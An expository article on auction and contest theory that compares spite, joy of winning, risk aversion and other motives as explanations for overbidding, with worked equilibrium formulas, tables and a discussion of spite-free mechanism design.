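# Spite and the Desire to Win in Auctions and Contests

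## Overbidding and the motives proposed for it

Overbidding means bidding more in an auction, or spending more in a contest, than theory predicts for people who care only about their own average profit. Economists have recorded it in laboratory experiments since the 1980s and still disagree about why people do it.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the object at 40 but bids 55, and she has only one rival. If he bids less than 40, the extra 15 makes no difference, because she would have won anyway and pays his bid either way. If he bids 50, she wins and pays 50 for something worth 40 to her. If he bids 70, he wins and pays 55 instead of 40. The extra 15 can therefore never earn her anything, but it can lose her money or make her rival pay more.

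She may dislike seeing him get a bargain and be willing to risk her own money to prevent it. She may like winning, so that the object and the victory together are worth 55 to her. Or she may have misunderstood the unusual rules.

### Auctions and what theory predicts in them

The example assumes that she knows what the object is worth to her and that learning his opinion of it would not change her mind. Auction theorists call this the private-value model. In the other standard model, the common-value auction, the object is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. An oil lease is the usual example. *A Survey of Auction Theory* (Klemperer, 2004) explains that the winner of a common-value auction tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and that a winner who fails to allow for this can pay too much. This kind of overpayment can happen without spite, which is one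 good reason to study motives with private values. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each participant a value and pays the winner the difference between that value and the price, which is called the winner's surplus.

First-price and second-price auctions both use sealed bids. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In an English auction, the price rises openly until one bidder remains. Theorists usually analyse a simplified version of the English auction in which the price rises continuously and bidders who drop out cannot return.

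In the second-price auction with private values, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy: it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. The case of 55 has already covered bidding too high. If she bids 30 instead of her value of 40 and he bids 35, she misses an object she could have had for 35. The same is true for any bid of his between 30 and 40, and outside that range bidding 30 gives her the same result as bidding 40. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) illustrates this with two graphs in which her surplus is flat on either side of the rival's bid. Her bid determines only whether she wins, and by bidding her value she wins when the price is below it and loses when the price is above it. This holds whatever she believes about the rival and whatever her attitude to risk. For the same reason, she should stay in an English auction until the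 price reaches 40.

In a first-price auction, by contrast, a winner who has bid her full value earns nothing, so bidders "shade" their bids below it, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* describes. How far a bidder should shade depends on how the others bid, and their best bids depend on hers. Theorists solve this problem by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing only her own. When values are secret, a strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to each possible value, and "better" means better on average, given what the bidder believes about the others.

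Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each have a value equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so a bidder with a value of 40 bids 20. Her rival also bids half his value, so she wins 40 per cent of the time and expects to earn 0.4 × 20 = 8. If she bids 25, she wins half the time but earns only 15 when she wins, an average of 7.5. A bid of 15 also averages 7.5. A bid of 25 is therefore overbidding, even though it is well below her value.

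Equilibrium is a weaker condition than dominance, and a second-price auction has equilibria in which self-interested people overbid. Nishimura and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, consider two bidders with values of 800 and 700 yen who know each other's values. If the second bids 900 and the first bids 100, neither can gain by changing their own bid, and the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Overbidding in a second-price auction is therefore defined relative to the dominant strategy, as bidding above one's own value.

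Experimental bidders depart from these predictions in a pattern that any explanation has to fit. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) summarized it as overbidding in first-price and second-price auctions, with far less in English auctions. They also warned that the evidence is less clear-cut than their summary. For instance, one early second-price experiment could not have found overbidding because it prohibited bids above value.

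### Contests

In a contest, the losers pay as well as the winner. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) gives lobbying, litigation and war as examples. The two standard models differ in how spending determines the winner. In a Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending, so a player who spends 15 against a rival's 30 has a one in three chance. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins.

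In the equilibrium of a Tullock contest with two players and a prize of 60, each player spends 15. Together they spend half the value of the prize, a fraction economists call the dissipation. Both would do better if neither spent anything and chance decided, but then either could win the prize by spending a tiny amount. In an all-pay auction for a prize of known value, a rival can beat any fixed bid by a penny, so in equilibrium the players choose their bids at random from a range. Laboratory players of the Tullock contest spend more than the equilibrium amount, by a median of 72 per cent across 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed.

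### Spite, joy of winning and two look-alikes

Suppose the two bidders in the opening example are dealers and the object is a clock. At least four motives could lead one of them to bid 55.

The first is spite, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to lower a rival's. The dealer does not know what her rival will bid and sees that she may end up with the clock at 50, but she bids 55 anyway because she wants him to pay more if he gets it. In Morgan and colleagues' model, a winner enjoys her surplus, while a loser feels worse in proportion to the winner's surplus. The spite weight, α, is how many units of her own payoff a person would give up to take one unit from a rival. At α = 0.5 she would pay up to 50 pence to cost him a pound. At α = 0 she is the standard self-interested bidder, and at α = 1 she cares only about relative payoff, the gap between her result and his.

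Overspending can reduce a rival's payoff much more than the spender's own. In the Tullock contest for a prize of 60, a player who spends 20 instead of 15 lowers her own average payoff by about 0.7 and her rival's by about 4.3. A spite weight of one sixth is enough to make the extra spending worthwhile.

Now suppose she has seen that his sealed bid is 70. She can bid 55, or even 69, without any risk. This is costless price-raising, which means making a rival pay more at no cost to oneself. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, whom Morgan and colleagues cite, distinguished two kinds of spite in 1971. He called an action "spiteful" if it harms others without benefiting oneself and "strongly spiteful" if it also harms oneself. Auction theorists model the strong kind. The weaker kind takes very little ill will, since a person who would never pay a penny to hurt a rival might still do it for nothing.

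An overbid can be free or costly, depending on what the bidder knows and how the rival responds. In the example where the item is worth 800 yen to the first bidder and 700 to the second, the second can bid 750 and cut the first's surplus from 100 to 50. But if the first anticipates this, he can lower his bid to 740, and she will then win and pay 740 for something worth 700 to her. In contests, raising a rival's burden this way is hardly ever free, because everyone expends their effort whether or not they win.

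Joy of winning is the extra value, w, that a person places on winning, beyond the value of the prize and regardless of how much the rival pays or earns. A dealer who would pay 15 for the pleasure of coming first treats the clock as worth 55, so bidding 55 is her dominant strategy. Theorists usually treat w as a fixed sum, though Sheremeta notes that it could equally vary with the size of the prize or the number of people beaten.

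The last motive is commercial. If the other dealer pays 15 more for the clock today, he has 15 less to bid against her next week. Raising a rival's costs looks like spite at the time, but she expects to earn the money back. In his 1967 survey of real auctions, quoted by Morgan and colleagues, Ralph Cassady told buyers that they might bid on a lot to "force a competitor to pay a higher price". The same worry came up in auctions of radio spectrum, where a telephone company short of cash might compete less well after overpaying for its licences. Firms can also have a stake in a rival's success. Bartling and Netzer, in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, mention companies that own shares in each other and bid in the same auction. Such a company has a financial interest in what its rival earns, whatever its feelings towards that rival.

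### Explanations that need none of these motives

A risk-averse bidder prefers a smaller, safer gain to a larger, riskier one, so in a first-price auction she bids higher, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. A bidder may also raise her first-price bid to avoid the regret of learning that she lost at a price she would gladly have paid. Another explanation is confusion, where bidders misread the odds. In *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016), for example, they overrate the extra chance of winning that a higher bid brings or underrate the losses. Noisy choice means that people pick better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. In a contest, most of the amounts they could choose by mistake are above the equilibrium. Someone who picked any sum up to the prize at random would spend half the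 prize on average. Overbidding also persists because bidders are slow to learn from a mistake that rarely loses them money. The dealer who bids 55, for example, loses money only when her rival's bid is between 40 and 55.

None of these explanations accounts for all overbidding. Risk aversion cannot explain a bid above value in a second-price auction, where bidding one's value is best whatever one's attitude to risk. It also does badly in contests, since more risk-averse people spend less in the experiments Sheremeta cites. Slow learning fits the difference in overbidding between second-price and English auctions fairly well, because a bidder in an English auction sees the price pass her value and can easily tell that she is overbidding. But, as Morgan and colleagues object, it does little to explain why people overbid in the first place.

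### Why a single bid settles little

A bid of 55 from someone with a value of 40 is consistent with a joy of winning worth 15, spite, knowledge of the rival's bid, a plan for a later auction, or confusion. Motives are even harder to identify in first-price auctions. Morgan and colleagues proved that for any spite weight, some degree of risk aversion produces exactly the same equilibrium bids, regardless of the number of bidders or the distribution of their values. Bids from such auctions alone therefore cannot distinguish spite from risk aversion, however many are collected.

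The motives can be distinguished by how bids change when other conditions change. The table shows what the dealer would bid for the clock under each motive, in a second-price auction against one rival. His value is secret except in the third column.

| Her motive | Ordinary case | She knows he will bid 70 | The rival is a computer bidding for nobody | They will never meet again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
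| Spite | above 40 | just under 70 | 40 | above 40 |
| Costless price-raising | 40 | just under 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Joy of winning (w = 15) | 55 | 55, or anything else under 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Raising a rival's costs | above 40 | just under 70 | 40 | 40 |

Morgan and colleagues proposed using a computer rival to distinguish spite from risk aversion, since a risk-averse bidder should not care whether her rival is a person or a computer. Andreoni, Che and Kim (2006) varied what bidders knew about their rivals' values, and Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, gave bidders signals about how strong their opponent was. Sheremeta asked people to compete in a contest for a prize worth nothing. A spiteful player has no reason to spend in that contest, because the rival has no winnings to lose, but someone who enjoys winning might spend anyway.

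Real people's behavior will not match the table exactly. Someone may hold a grudge against a computer. And if people enjoy winning because they beat another person, a computer rival removes that pleasure as well as the target for spite, so a fall in bids would be consistent with both spite and the desire to win.

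## How spite and joy of winning change bids in auction theory

Morgan and colleagues made one change to the standard private-value model, giving a loser minus α times the winner's surplus instead of nothing. If α is 0.5 and the winner pays 50 for a clock worth 70 to him, the loser feels as if she had lost 10. All bidders have the same α, care about average results but not risk, and privately draw their values from the same distribution.

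The algebra is shortest with two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On this scale, the dealer who valued the clock at 40 values it at 0.4. In the numerical examples, she and her rival both have an α of 0.5 unless stated otherwise, and both use the same rule to turn a value into a bid.

### Spite in first-price auctions

Without spite she bids 0.20, half her value. Raising her bid to 0.21 would cost her 0.01 in the 40 per cent of cases where she wins anyway, or 0.004 on average. She would also beat a rival whose value lies between 0.40 and 0.42. That happens 2 per cent of the time and earns her about 0.20, which is also about 0.004 on average, so the gain offsets the cost.

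Spite adds to a bidder's gain from raising her bid. The rival she would now beat was about to pay about 0.20 for something worth a little over 0.40 to him, so he loses a surplus of about 0.20. At α = 0.5, his loss is worth 0.10 to her, or 0.002 on average. Both bidders therefore raise their bids until the higher price cancels the extra gain.

To find where they stop, suppose he bids a fraction s of his value. Her bid of b then wins with probability b/s, and her average payoff is

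(b/s)(v − b) − α(1 − s)(1 − b²/s²)/2

The part before the minus sign is what she earns by winning, and the rest is what she suffers when he wins. Setting the derivative with respect to b equal to zero gives v − 2b + αb(1 − s)/s = 0. In equilibrium she bids the same fraction of her value as he does, so b = sv, and the equation reduces to 1 − 2s + α(1 − s) = 0. Solving for s gives the equilibrium bid:

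b(v) = v(1 + α)/(2 + α)

At α = 0.5, the bid is 0.6v. A bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.24 instead of the standard 0.2, and a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.54 instead of 0.45. The excess grows with value because the rival a bidder only just beats has the same value as she does, and so has more surplus to lose when that value is higher. However large α becomes, the fraction of value that she bids stays below 1, so spite never pushes a first-price bid above the bidder's value.

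Spite raises bids less when there are more rivals. With n bidders, each bids a fraction 1 − 1/(n + α(n − 1)) of their value. Five self-interested bidders already bid 0.80 of their values, and an α of 0.5 raises that only to about 0.86.

### Spite in second-price auctions

The standard bid is now her full value of 0.40, but she could bid 0.41 instead. If his value is between 0.40 and 0.41, she wins and pays slightly more than the clock is worth to her, which costs her about 0.00005 on average. If his value is above 0.41, which happens 59 per cent of the time, he wins and pays 0.01 more. At α = 0.5 that is worth about 0.003 to her on average, roughly sixty times the cost. Because a small increase above her value costs so little, any α above zero is enough to make her bid more than her value, so bidding one's value is no longer a dominant strategy.

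How far she goes depends on what he does. If he bids his value and her α is 1, Morgan and colleagues show that her best bid is halfway between her value and 1, which is 0.70. Averaged over all the values she might have, this earns her 1/12 in relative payoff, against zero for bidding truthfully. But a spiteful rival also bids above his value, so beating him by accident costs more. When both are spiteful, the equilibrium bid is

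b(v) = [(1 + α)v + α]/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, a bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.60. With α = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.75v + 0.25, so she bids 0.55 and a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.925.

At a bid of 0.55, her gain from bidding slightly more equals her loss. Suppose she bids 0.0075 more. She then also beats rivals with values between 0.40 and 0.41, which happens 1 per cent of the time, and pays about 0.55 for something worth 0.40 to her, so she loses 0.15. The rival would have lost about the same amount by winning, and she would have enjoyed his loss at half its size, so she gives up another 0.075. Averaged over all cases, these losses come to 0.00225. In the 60 per cent of cases where the rival has the higher value, he pays 0.0075 more. She enjoys that at half its size, so her average gain is also 0.00225.

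The excess is 0.15 at a value of 0.4, 0.025 at 0.9, and zero at 1. It shrinks because a bidder with a high value usually wins, so she seldom sets her rival's price. Spite therefore adds most to the lowest bids in a second-price auction, whereas in a first-price auction it adds most to the highest.

The second-price formula also holds for any number of bidders. A person's bid affects the result only when at most one rival bids above her, and in those cases she is effectively in a two-person auction.

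The upward pressure on bids does not depend on the exact form of the preferences. A higher bid lowers the rival's expected surplus in both formats, so anyone who dislikes that surplus has a reason to bid more, at least starting from the standard equilibrium. Morgan and colleagues also find that bids rise when bidders care about one representative rival instead of the winner. However, they assume that everyone is equally spiteful, and they do not address common-value auctions.

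A bidder may also dislike only some of her rivals. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (Chen and Kempe, 2012) studies auctions in which each bidder has the same number of enemies and is indifferent to everyone else. Its formulas imply that bids depend on a bidder's average spite across all her rivals. If each of five bidders has an α of 0.5 towards one enemy and zero towards the other three rivals, they all bid as if they had an α of 0.125 towards everybody. A feud between two people in a crowded auction should therefore be hard to detect from sealed bids.

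### Joy of winning and risk aversion

A joy of winning of 0.1 raises every bid by exactly 0.1 in both second-price and first-price auctions, whatever the bidder's value. In a second-price auction, the bid rises from v to v + 0.1. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid rises from v/2 to v/2 + 0.1. The bidder adds the full 0.1 to her bid, though she bids only half of v, because her rival enjoys winning too and even a bidder with a value of zero now has 0.1 to compete for.

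Risk aversion, by contrast, raises bids only in first-price auctions. Economists often model it by assuming that a gain of t gives satisfaction t^ρ, with ρ below 1, so doubling the gain less than doubles the satisfaction.

The table gives two bidders' equilibrium bids and the average price the seller receives.

| Motive | First-price bid at 0.4 | First-price bid at 0.9 | Second-price bid at 0.4 | Second-price bid at 0.9 | Average first-price revenue | Average second-price revenue |
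|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spite (α = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.925 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Joy of winning (w = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Risk aversion (ρ = 2/3) | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The first-price bids for spite and risk aversion match when ρ = 1/(1 + α), an equivalence that Morgan and colleagues proved. Each motive makes a bidder willing to give up more profit for a better chance of winning. A spiteful bidder with α = 0.5 who just beats a rival with the same value gains her own surplus and destroys an equal surplus of his, so the win is worth 1.5 times what it is worth to a self-interested bidder. A risk-averse bidder with ρ = 2/3 would give up 1.5 per cent of her surplus to raise her chance of winning by 1 per cent. Both bidders therefore trade profit for probability at the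 same rate and choose the same bid.

Morgan and colleagues compare these predictions with an experiment by Holt and Sherman, who ran two-bidder first-price auctions with uniformly distributed values. Holt and Sherman fitted a line to the bids and found a slope of 0.667 and an intercept not significantly different from zero. The spite formula gives a slope of exactly two thirds at α = 1, which would mean the participants cared only about relative payoff. But risk aversion gives the same line at ρ = 0.5, and Holt and Sherman, who interpreted their data as risk aversion, estimated ρ at 0.47.

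The same data do count against a fixed joy of winning, which would raise the intercept but leave the slope at one half. It would also make people with low values bid more than the object is worth to them. With w = 0.1, someone with a value of 0.1 would bid 0.15 in a first-price auction and lose money whenever she won. Morgan and colleagues called this prediction odd and knew of no study that had confirmed it.

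However, the evidence is weaker against a joy of winning that grows with the prize, a possibility Sheremeta raised. If winning added a third to the object's value v, bidders would act as if it were worth 4v/3 and bid half of that, which is again two thirds of v. Second-price auctions would distinguish this from spite, because the amount bid above value would increase with value, while under spite it shrinks.

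Since risk aversion has no effect on second-price bids, Morgan and colleagues also suggest having the same people bid in both formats. If spite causes overbidding, the people who overbid most in one format should overbid most in the other. If risk aversion explains all of the first-price overbidding, how much someone overbids in one format should be unrelated to how much they overbid in the other. A correlation would not prove spite, though, because people who enjoy winning would also overbid in both.

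The values an analyst infers from bids depend on the motive the analyst assumes. An analyst who sees a first-price bid of 0.40 and assumes self-interest will conclude that the bidder's value is 0.80, but the value is 0.60 if the bidders have an α of 1. A seller who used the inflated estimate to set a minimum price could set it too high.

### Revenue and English auctions

In 1981 Roger Myerson showed that the usual auction formats bring the seller the same average revenue when bidders are self-interested, risk-neutral and alike. In the two-bidder example, that revenue is one third. When the bidders are spiteful, with α = 0.5, it rises to 0.40 in a first-price auction and 0.50 in a second-price auction. Morgan and colleagues prove that the second-price auction brings in more than the first-price auction for any distribution of values and any number of bidders, provided α is above 0 and at most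 1.

Risk aversion gives the opposite ranking because it raises first-price bids and leaves second-price bids unchanged. A fixed joy of winning raises both by the same amount, so the tie remains. An experimenter could therefore compare the motives using sale prices alone, but the comparison is reliable only if bidders have just one of these motives. Bidders who are both spiteful and risk-averse could produce either ranking or a tie, and Morgan and colleagues accept that there is good evidence of risk aversion.

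The revenue gap for two bidders is α/[(2 + α)(1 + 2α)]. Morgan and colleagues write that it shrinks as α rises, but by their formula it grows from zero at α = 0 to about 0.11 at α = 1, then shrinks. This matters for comparing their results with those in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2007), which allows much stronger spite.

In Brandt and colleagues' model, a bidder maximises (1 − a) times her own profit minus a times her rivals' profits, where a is the weight she puts on rivals. Dividing by 1 − a doesn't change her choices and leaves her own profit minus a/(1 − a) times theirs, so α = a/(1 − a). A weight of one third corresponds to α = 0.5, and equal weights correspond to α = 1. *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions* (Vetsikas and Jennings, 2007) uses the same weights and gives the second-price bid for uniformly distributed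 values as (v + a)/(1 + a). For a value of 0.4 and a weight of one third, this is 0.55, the same bid as before.

When a reaches 1, bidders no longer care about their own profit, and α is infinite. Brandt and colleagues found that the two formats bring in equal revenue only in this case and when bidders are purely self-interested. In the formulas, as α grows, first-price bids approach bidders' full values, and second-price bids approach the point halfway between those values and 1. The average price approaches two thirds in both formats. With two bidders, that is also the average of the higher value, so the winner's average surplus approaches zero.

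Brandt and colleagues also found that revealing everyone's values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions. When bidders know each other's values, theory may not determine the price in a first-price auction. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example with two bidders who value an item at 5 and 10 and have an α of 0.1. At prices below about 5.5, the low-value bidder would rather win than let his rival buy the item at that price. At prices above about 9.5, the high-value bidder would rather let the other bidder win and overpay. Any price in between can be an equilibrium. In an English auction, the low-value bidder can safely push the price up to 9.5, because he knows his rival will not leave before then.

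When values are secret and there are only two bidders, the English auction has the same equilibrium as the second-price auction. With an α of 0.5, the dealer stays in until the price reaches 0.55. But with three or more bidders, a bidder who drops out while at least two others are still bidding cannot affect the final price, so she has no spiteful reason to stay beyond her value. In the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues construct, bidders leave at their values until two remain, and those two then bid as they would in a second-price auction.

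Suppose three bidders with an α of 0.5 have values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. In a second-price auction they bid 0.475, 0.55 and 0.925, and the winner pays 0.55. In an English auction the bidder with a value of 0.3 leaves at 0.3 and the bidder with a value of 0.4 leaves at 0.55, so the winner still pays 0.55. The seller earns the same in both auctions, but in the English auction one of the two losers bids her true value, and with ten bidders eight of the nine losers would.

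This partly fits the laboratory finding that bidders overbid less in English auctions. Spite can explain why most losers drop out close to their values, but not why the final price is close to the second-highest value, because the last two bidders should keep bidding past that value. It also doesn't explain why two-person English and second-price auctions would differ. Even the prediction about early exits is uncertain, because Morgan and colleagues note a continuum of other equilibria in which bidders drop out at different prices while three or more remain.

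Vetsikas and Jennings studied auctions of several identical items in which each bidder wants only one. If all winners pay the highest losing bid, the second-price formula holds for any number of items. If they all pay the lowest winning bid, which generalises the first-price auction, sufficiently spiteful bidders bid above their values. With three items, this happens once α, here applied to the rivals' combined profit, passes 0.5. A high bid is less risky in such an auction than it would be with only one item for sale, because a winner often pays less than she bid.

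### Bidders who are not equally spiteful

Bidders in an auction need not all have the same α. Sharma and Sandholm gave two bidders different weights and assumed that each knows the other's. They found that both bid according to the formulas above, but with an adjusted weight, which they call "expressed" spite. It equals the bidder's own α multiplied by (1 − the rival's α)/(1 − the bidder's own α).

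The adjustment exaggerates the difference in spite between the two bidders. A bidder with an α of 0.5 bids as if her α were 1 when her rival is self-interested, and as if it were 0.1 when her rival has an α of 0.9. This makes sense in a first-price auction, because a self-interested rival bids well below his value and so has more surplus for her to destroy than a very spiteful rival, who bids close to his value.

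When all bidders are equally spiteful, the one with the highest value still wins, so spite changes the price but not the winner. Unequal spite can also change who wins. In Sharma and Sandholm's example of a first-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.9 and a spite coefficient α of 0.1 bids 0.46. Her rival has a value of only 0.7 but an α of 0.7, so he bids 0.53 and wins. Economists call this outcome inefficient because both could gain if he then sold her the object at a price between 0.7 and 0.9.

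The bid of 0.53 cannot be an equilibrium bid. By the same formula, the bidder with the α of 0.1 never bids more than 0.51, even if her value is 1, so her rival could bid just above 0.51 and still be certain of winning. Sharma and Sandholm also report that very unequal spite reverses the revenue ranking, with 0.63 from a first-price auction and 0.49 from a second-price auction when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. That result relies on the same formulas and has the same problem.

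The inefficiency can arise without them. If two people with different spite weights would bid differently at the same value, the one who would bid higher will sometimes win despite valuing the item slightly less than the other.

### Auctions that leave no free way to hurt a rival

A seller who wants revenue may welcome spite. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) designed a revenue-maximising auction for such bidders that sometimes pays the losers when another bidder wins. A government that sells licences may have other aims, such as giving them to the firms that value them most or protecting bidders from rivals who drive up the price they pay.

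Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, asked which auctions make that kind of interference impossible. Their bidders are less spiteful than those of Morgan and colleagues, with a spite weight of zero, and raise a rival's price only when doing so costs them nothing. Aradhye and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that shareholders do not usually accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor.

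They call a set of bids a spite-free Nash equilibrium if no bidder can raise her own payoff by changing only her own bid, and no bidder can hurt a rival that way without lowering her own payoff or helping another rival. An auction satisfies their condition if truthful bidding is such an equilibrium for every possible combination of values. They also require that a truthful bidder never loses money by taking part.

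The condition is strict because it covers "every possible combination", so truthful bidding must remain best even for a bidder who knows everyone's values. The second-price auction fails because a spiteful dealer who has seen her rival's higher bid can raise her own bid and make him pay more, without paying anything herself. The first-price auction fails because bidders do better by bidding less than their values.

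Aradhye and colleagues prove that only one type of auction satisfies the condition. In it, the seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and sets a price for each in advance. She then offers the object to each bidder in turn, at that bidder's price, until someone accepts or the list ends.

This works because nobody can change the price that another person pays. Proving that nothing else works is harder, but the main steps are intuitive. If a loser could raise the winner's price by changing her bid, she would do so. If the winner's price depended on his own bid, he would misstate his value to pay less. Each person's price must therefore be independent of all the bids.

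The seller must decide beforehand who gets the object if two people are both willing to pay their fixed prices. If the seller chose the higher bidder, the loser would exaggerate her bid, since she could win without paying more than her fixed price. The full proof also shows that in auctions of this type, a bidder cannot hurt one rival while helping another without making herself worse off.

Two impossibility results follow. If the seller must treat bidders equally, so that swapping their names while leaving the bids alone merely swaps their results, the only remaining rule is never to sell. A fixed order violates this requirement because whoever comes first has an advantage. The same result holds if the seller must be efficient, which Aradhye and colleagues define as never letting someone win when another person has bid more. A fixed order can violate this too, since the first bidder may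 accept a price of 0.5 with a value of 0.6 while the next has a value of 0.9.

Both results are narrower than they sound. Refusing to sell counts as efficient under this definition only because there is no winner to compare with anyone else, even though it wastes the object's whole value by leaving it with a seller who has no use for it. The result on equal treatment is limited because the model covers only rules in which the bids determine the outcome. A seller could instead draw the order by lot and charge everyone the same price. Each bidder would have the same chance before the draw, and truthful answers would still be best after it.

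The sequence of offers can also perform quite well. With two bidders and uniform values, the seller earns most by asking the first for 0.625 and the second for 0.5. This brings her 0.39 on average, more than the 0.33 from a second-price auction with truthful bidders and no minimum price. But she keeps the object 31 per cent of the time. As the number of similar bidders grows, she can set the prices closer to the highest possible value and still expect someone to accept, so the loss of efficiency gradually disappears.

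Selling several items at once, as in some auctions of mobile-phone licences, is harder. A bidder who is indifferent between two bundles can choose the one her rival wanted. Aradhye and colleagues recover a positive result for identical items when each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last, but they have no general answer.

Their protection does not extend to bidders who would pay to hurt a rival. Suppose the first bidder in the two-person sequence values the object at 0.6 and has an α of 0.5. If she refuses the price of 0.625, the second bidder has an even chance of accepting 0.5, and his expected surplus is 0.125. Her spite makes that feel like a loss of 0.0625. Buying at 0.625 loses her only 0.025, so she buys the object to keep it from him. Bartling and Netzer tried to deal with bidders like her by designing an externality-robust auction, which they later tested in the laboratory.

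## How relative payoff and joy of winning change effort in contest theory

The effect of spite and joy of winning on effort in a Tullock contest is easiest to work out with two players.

Suppose one player spends x and her rival spends y on a prize worth V to each of them. She wins with probability x/(x + y), so her average payoff is

xV/(x + y) − x

When a player spends x and her rival spends y, an extra unit of spending raises her chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². She spends more until that increase, multiplied by the prize value V, equals the one unit it costs. In equilibrium both players spend the same amount, so the increase is 1/(4x) and each spends V/4. For a prize of 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and earns 25 on average after subtracting her spending.

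A spiteful player subtracts α times her rival's payoff from her own. Her effort lowers his chance of winning by as much as it raises hers, and it does not change what he spends. Winning is therefore worth V to her for the prize itself, plus αV for keeping it from him. She behaves like a self-interested player competing for a prize of (1 + α)V, so two equally spiteful players each spend (1 + α)V/4. If the players instead feel a joy of winning worth w, each competes for a prize of V + w and spends (V + w)/4.

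The median overspending of 72 per cent that Sheremeta found would mean spending 43 on a prize of 100. Either an α of 0.72 or a w of 72 predicts exactly that. In both cases the player acts as if the prize were 172 and has the same best reply to any amount the rival spends, so an experimenter could not distinguish between the two by varying the rival's spending.

Someone with neither motive could also spend 43. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) show that overestimating how much their effort affects the result can lead players to spend more in total than the prize is worth. But when this overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, more of it lowers equilibrium effort.

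### Changing the prize and the number of players

When the prize is worthless, a spiteful player spends nothing, but a player whose joy of winning, w, is 72 still spends 18. If the prize rises from 100 to 200, the amount that spite adds to self-interested spending doubles from 18 to 36, while the amount that joy of winning adds stays at 18.

Players may have both motives, as in the model that *Facing Your Opponents* (Mago, Samak and Sheremeta, 2016) fits to its experimental data. With two players, and spite that concerns only the rival's money, each spends [(1 + α)V + w]/4, where V is the prize, α is the strength of spite and w is the joy of winning. An experimenter could repeat the contest with different prize values, plot effort against the prize, and calculate α from the slope and w from the intercept.

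With more than two players, the prediction depends on what a spiteful person is spiteful about. When she raises her chance of winning by one percentage point, her rivals' chances fall by one point in total. If she puts a weight of α on each rival's payoff, that is worth α times as much to her as her own gain, however many rivals there are. If she puts α on the rivals' average payoff, the harm is spread over n − 1 people and counts for only α/(n − 1) as much. The equilibrium efforts are

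- V(n − 1)/n² for self-interested players,
- (1 + α)V(n − 1)/n² for players who weigh each rival separately,
- V(n − 1 + α)/n² for players who weigh the rivals' average.

With four players and an α of 0.72, people who weigh each rival's payoff separately still overspend by 72 per cent, but those who weigh their rivals' average payoff overspend by only 24 per cent. Weighing each rival separately describes someone who resents whoever wins, as the losers do in Morgan and colleagues' auction model, while weighing the average describes someone who wants to do better than the typical player.

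The table shows what each player spends when α is 0.72. The fixed joy of winning is 72, and the proportional joy of winning is 72 per cent of the prize.

| Motive | Prize 100, two players | Prize 0, two players | Prize 200, two players | Prize 100, four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 25 | 0 | 50 | 18.75 |
| Spite towards the rivals' average | 43 | 0 | 86 | 23.25 |
| Spite towards each rival | 43 | 0 | 86 | 32.25 |
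| Fixed joy of winning | 43 | 18 | 68 | 32.25 |
| Proportional joy of winning | 43 | 0 | 86 | 32.25 |

Spending on a worthless prize is therefore evidence against pure spite. Joy of winning might grow with the prize, so people who spend nothing on a worthless prize could still enjoy winning a valuable one. If joy of winning is proportional to the prize, it matches spite towards each rival in every column. Varying the group size would not distinguish the two motives either if people enjoy a victory more when they have beaten more opponents, which Sheremeta suggests is possible.

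Unequal prizes would separate these two motives. Suppose winning is worth 100 to her and 200 to him, and both know it. If joy of winning is proportional to the prize, she acts as if her prize were 172 and he acts as if his were 344, so she spends 38 and he spends 76. If they are spiteful instead, each also values keeping the prize from the other. She then acts as if her prize were 244 and he acts as if his were 272, so she spends 61 and he spends 68. A spiteful player spends heavily to keep a large prize from someone else, even when it would be worth much less to her.

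Sheremeta lists several experiments in which participants lost money on average. Spite towards the rivals' average could explain these losses on its own only if α were above 1, because total spending reaches the value of the prize when α is 1, whatever the number of players. A fixed joy of winning can explain them more easily, since with four players w need only be more than a third of the prize.

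Spite has an even stronger effect in the all-pay auction. Two self-interested players bid randomly between zero and V, and their bids total V on average. Replacing V with (1 + α)V again gives the spiteful equilibrium, so at α = 0.72, bids for a prize of 100 range up to 172 and the two bids total 172 on average.

### Why selection can favour overspending

The biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1970 that natural selection could produce spite, even though spiteful players give up money and might be expected to lose out in competition. According to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, he predicted that spite might evolve where animals direct it at individuals less closely related to them than average. The paper also discusses an explanation that does not depend on kinship. Another biologist, Verner, suggested that an animal might defend a larger territory than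 is best for it because this keeps limited resources from all its neighbours.

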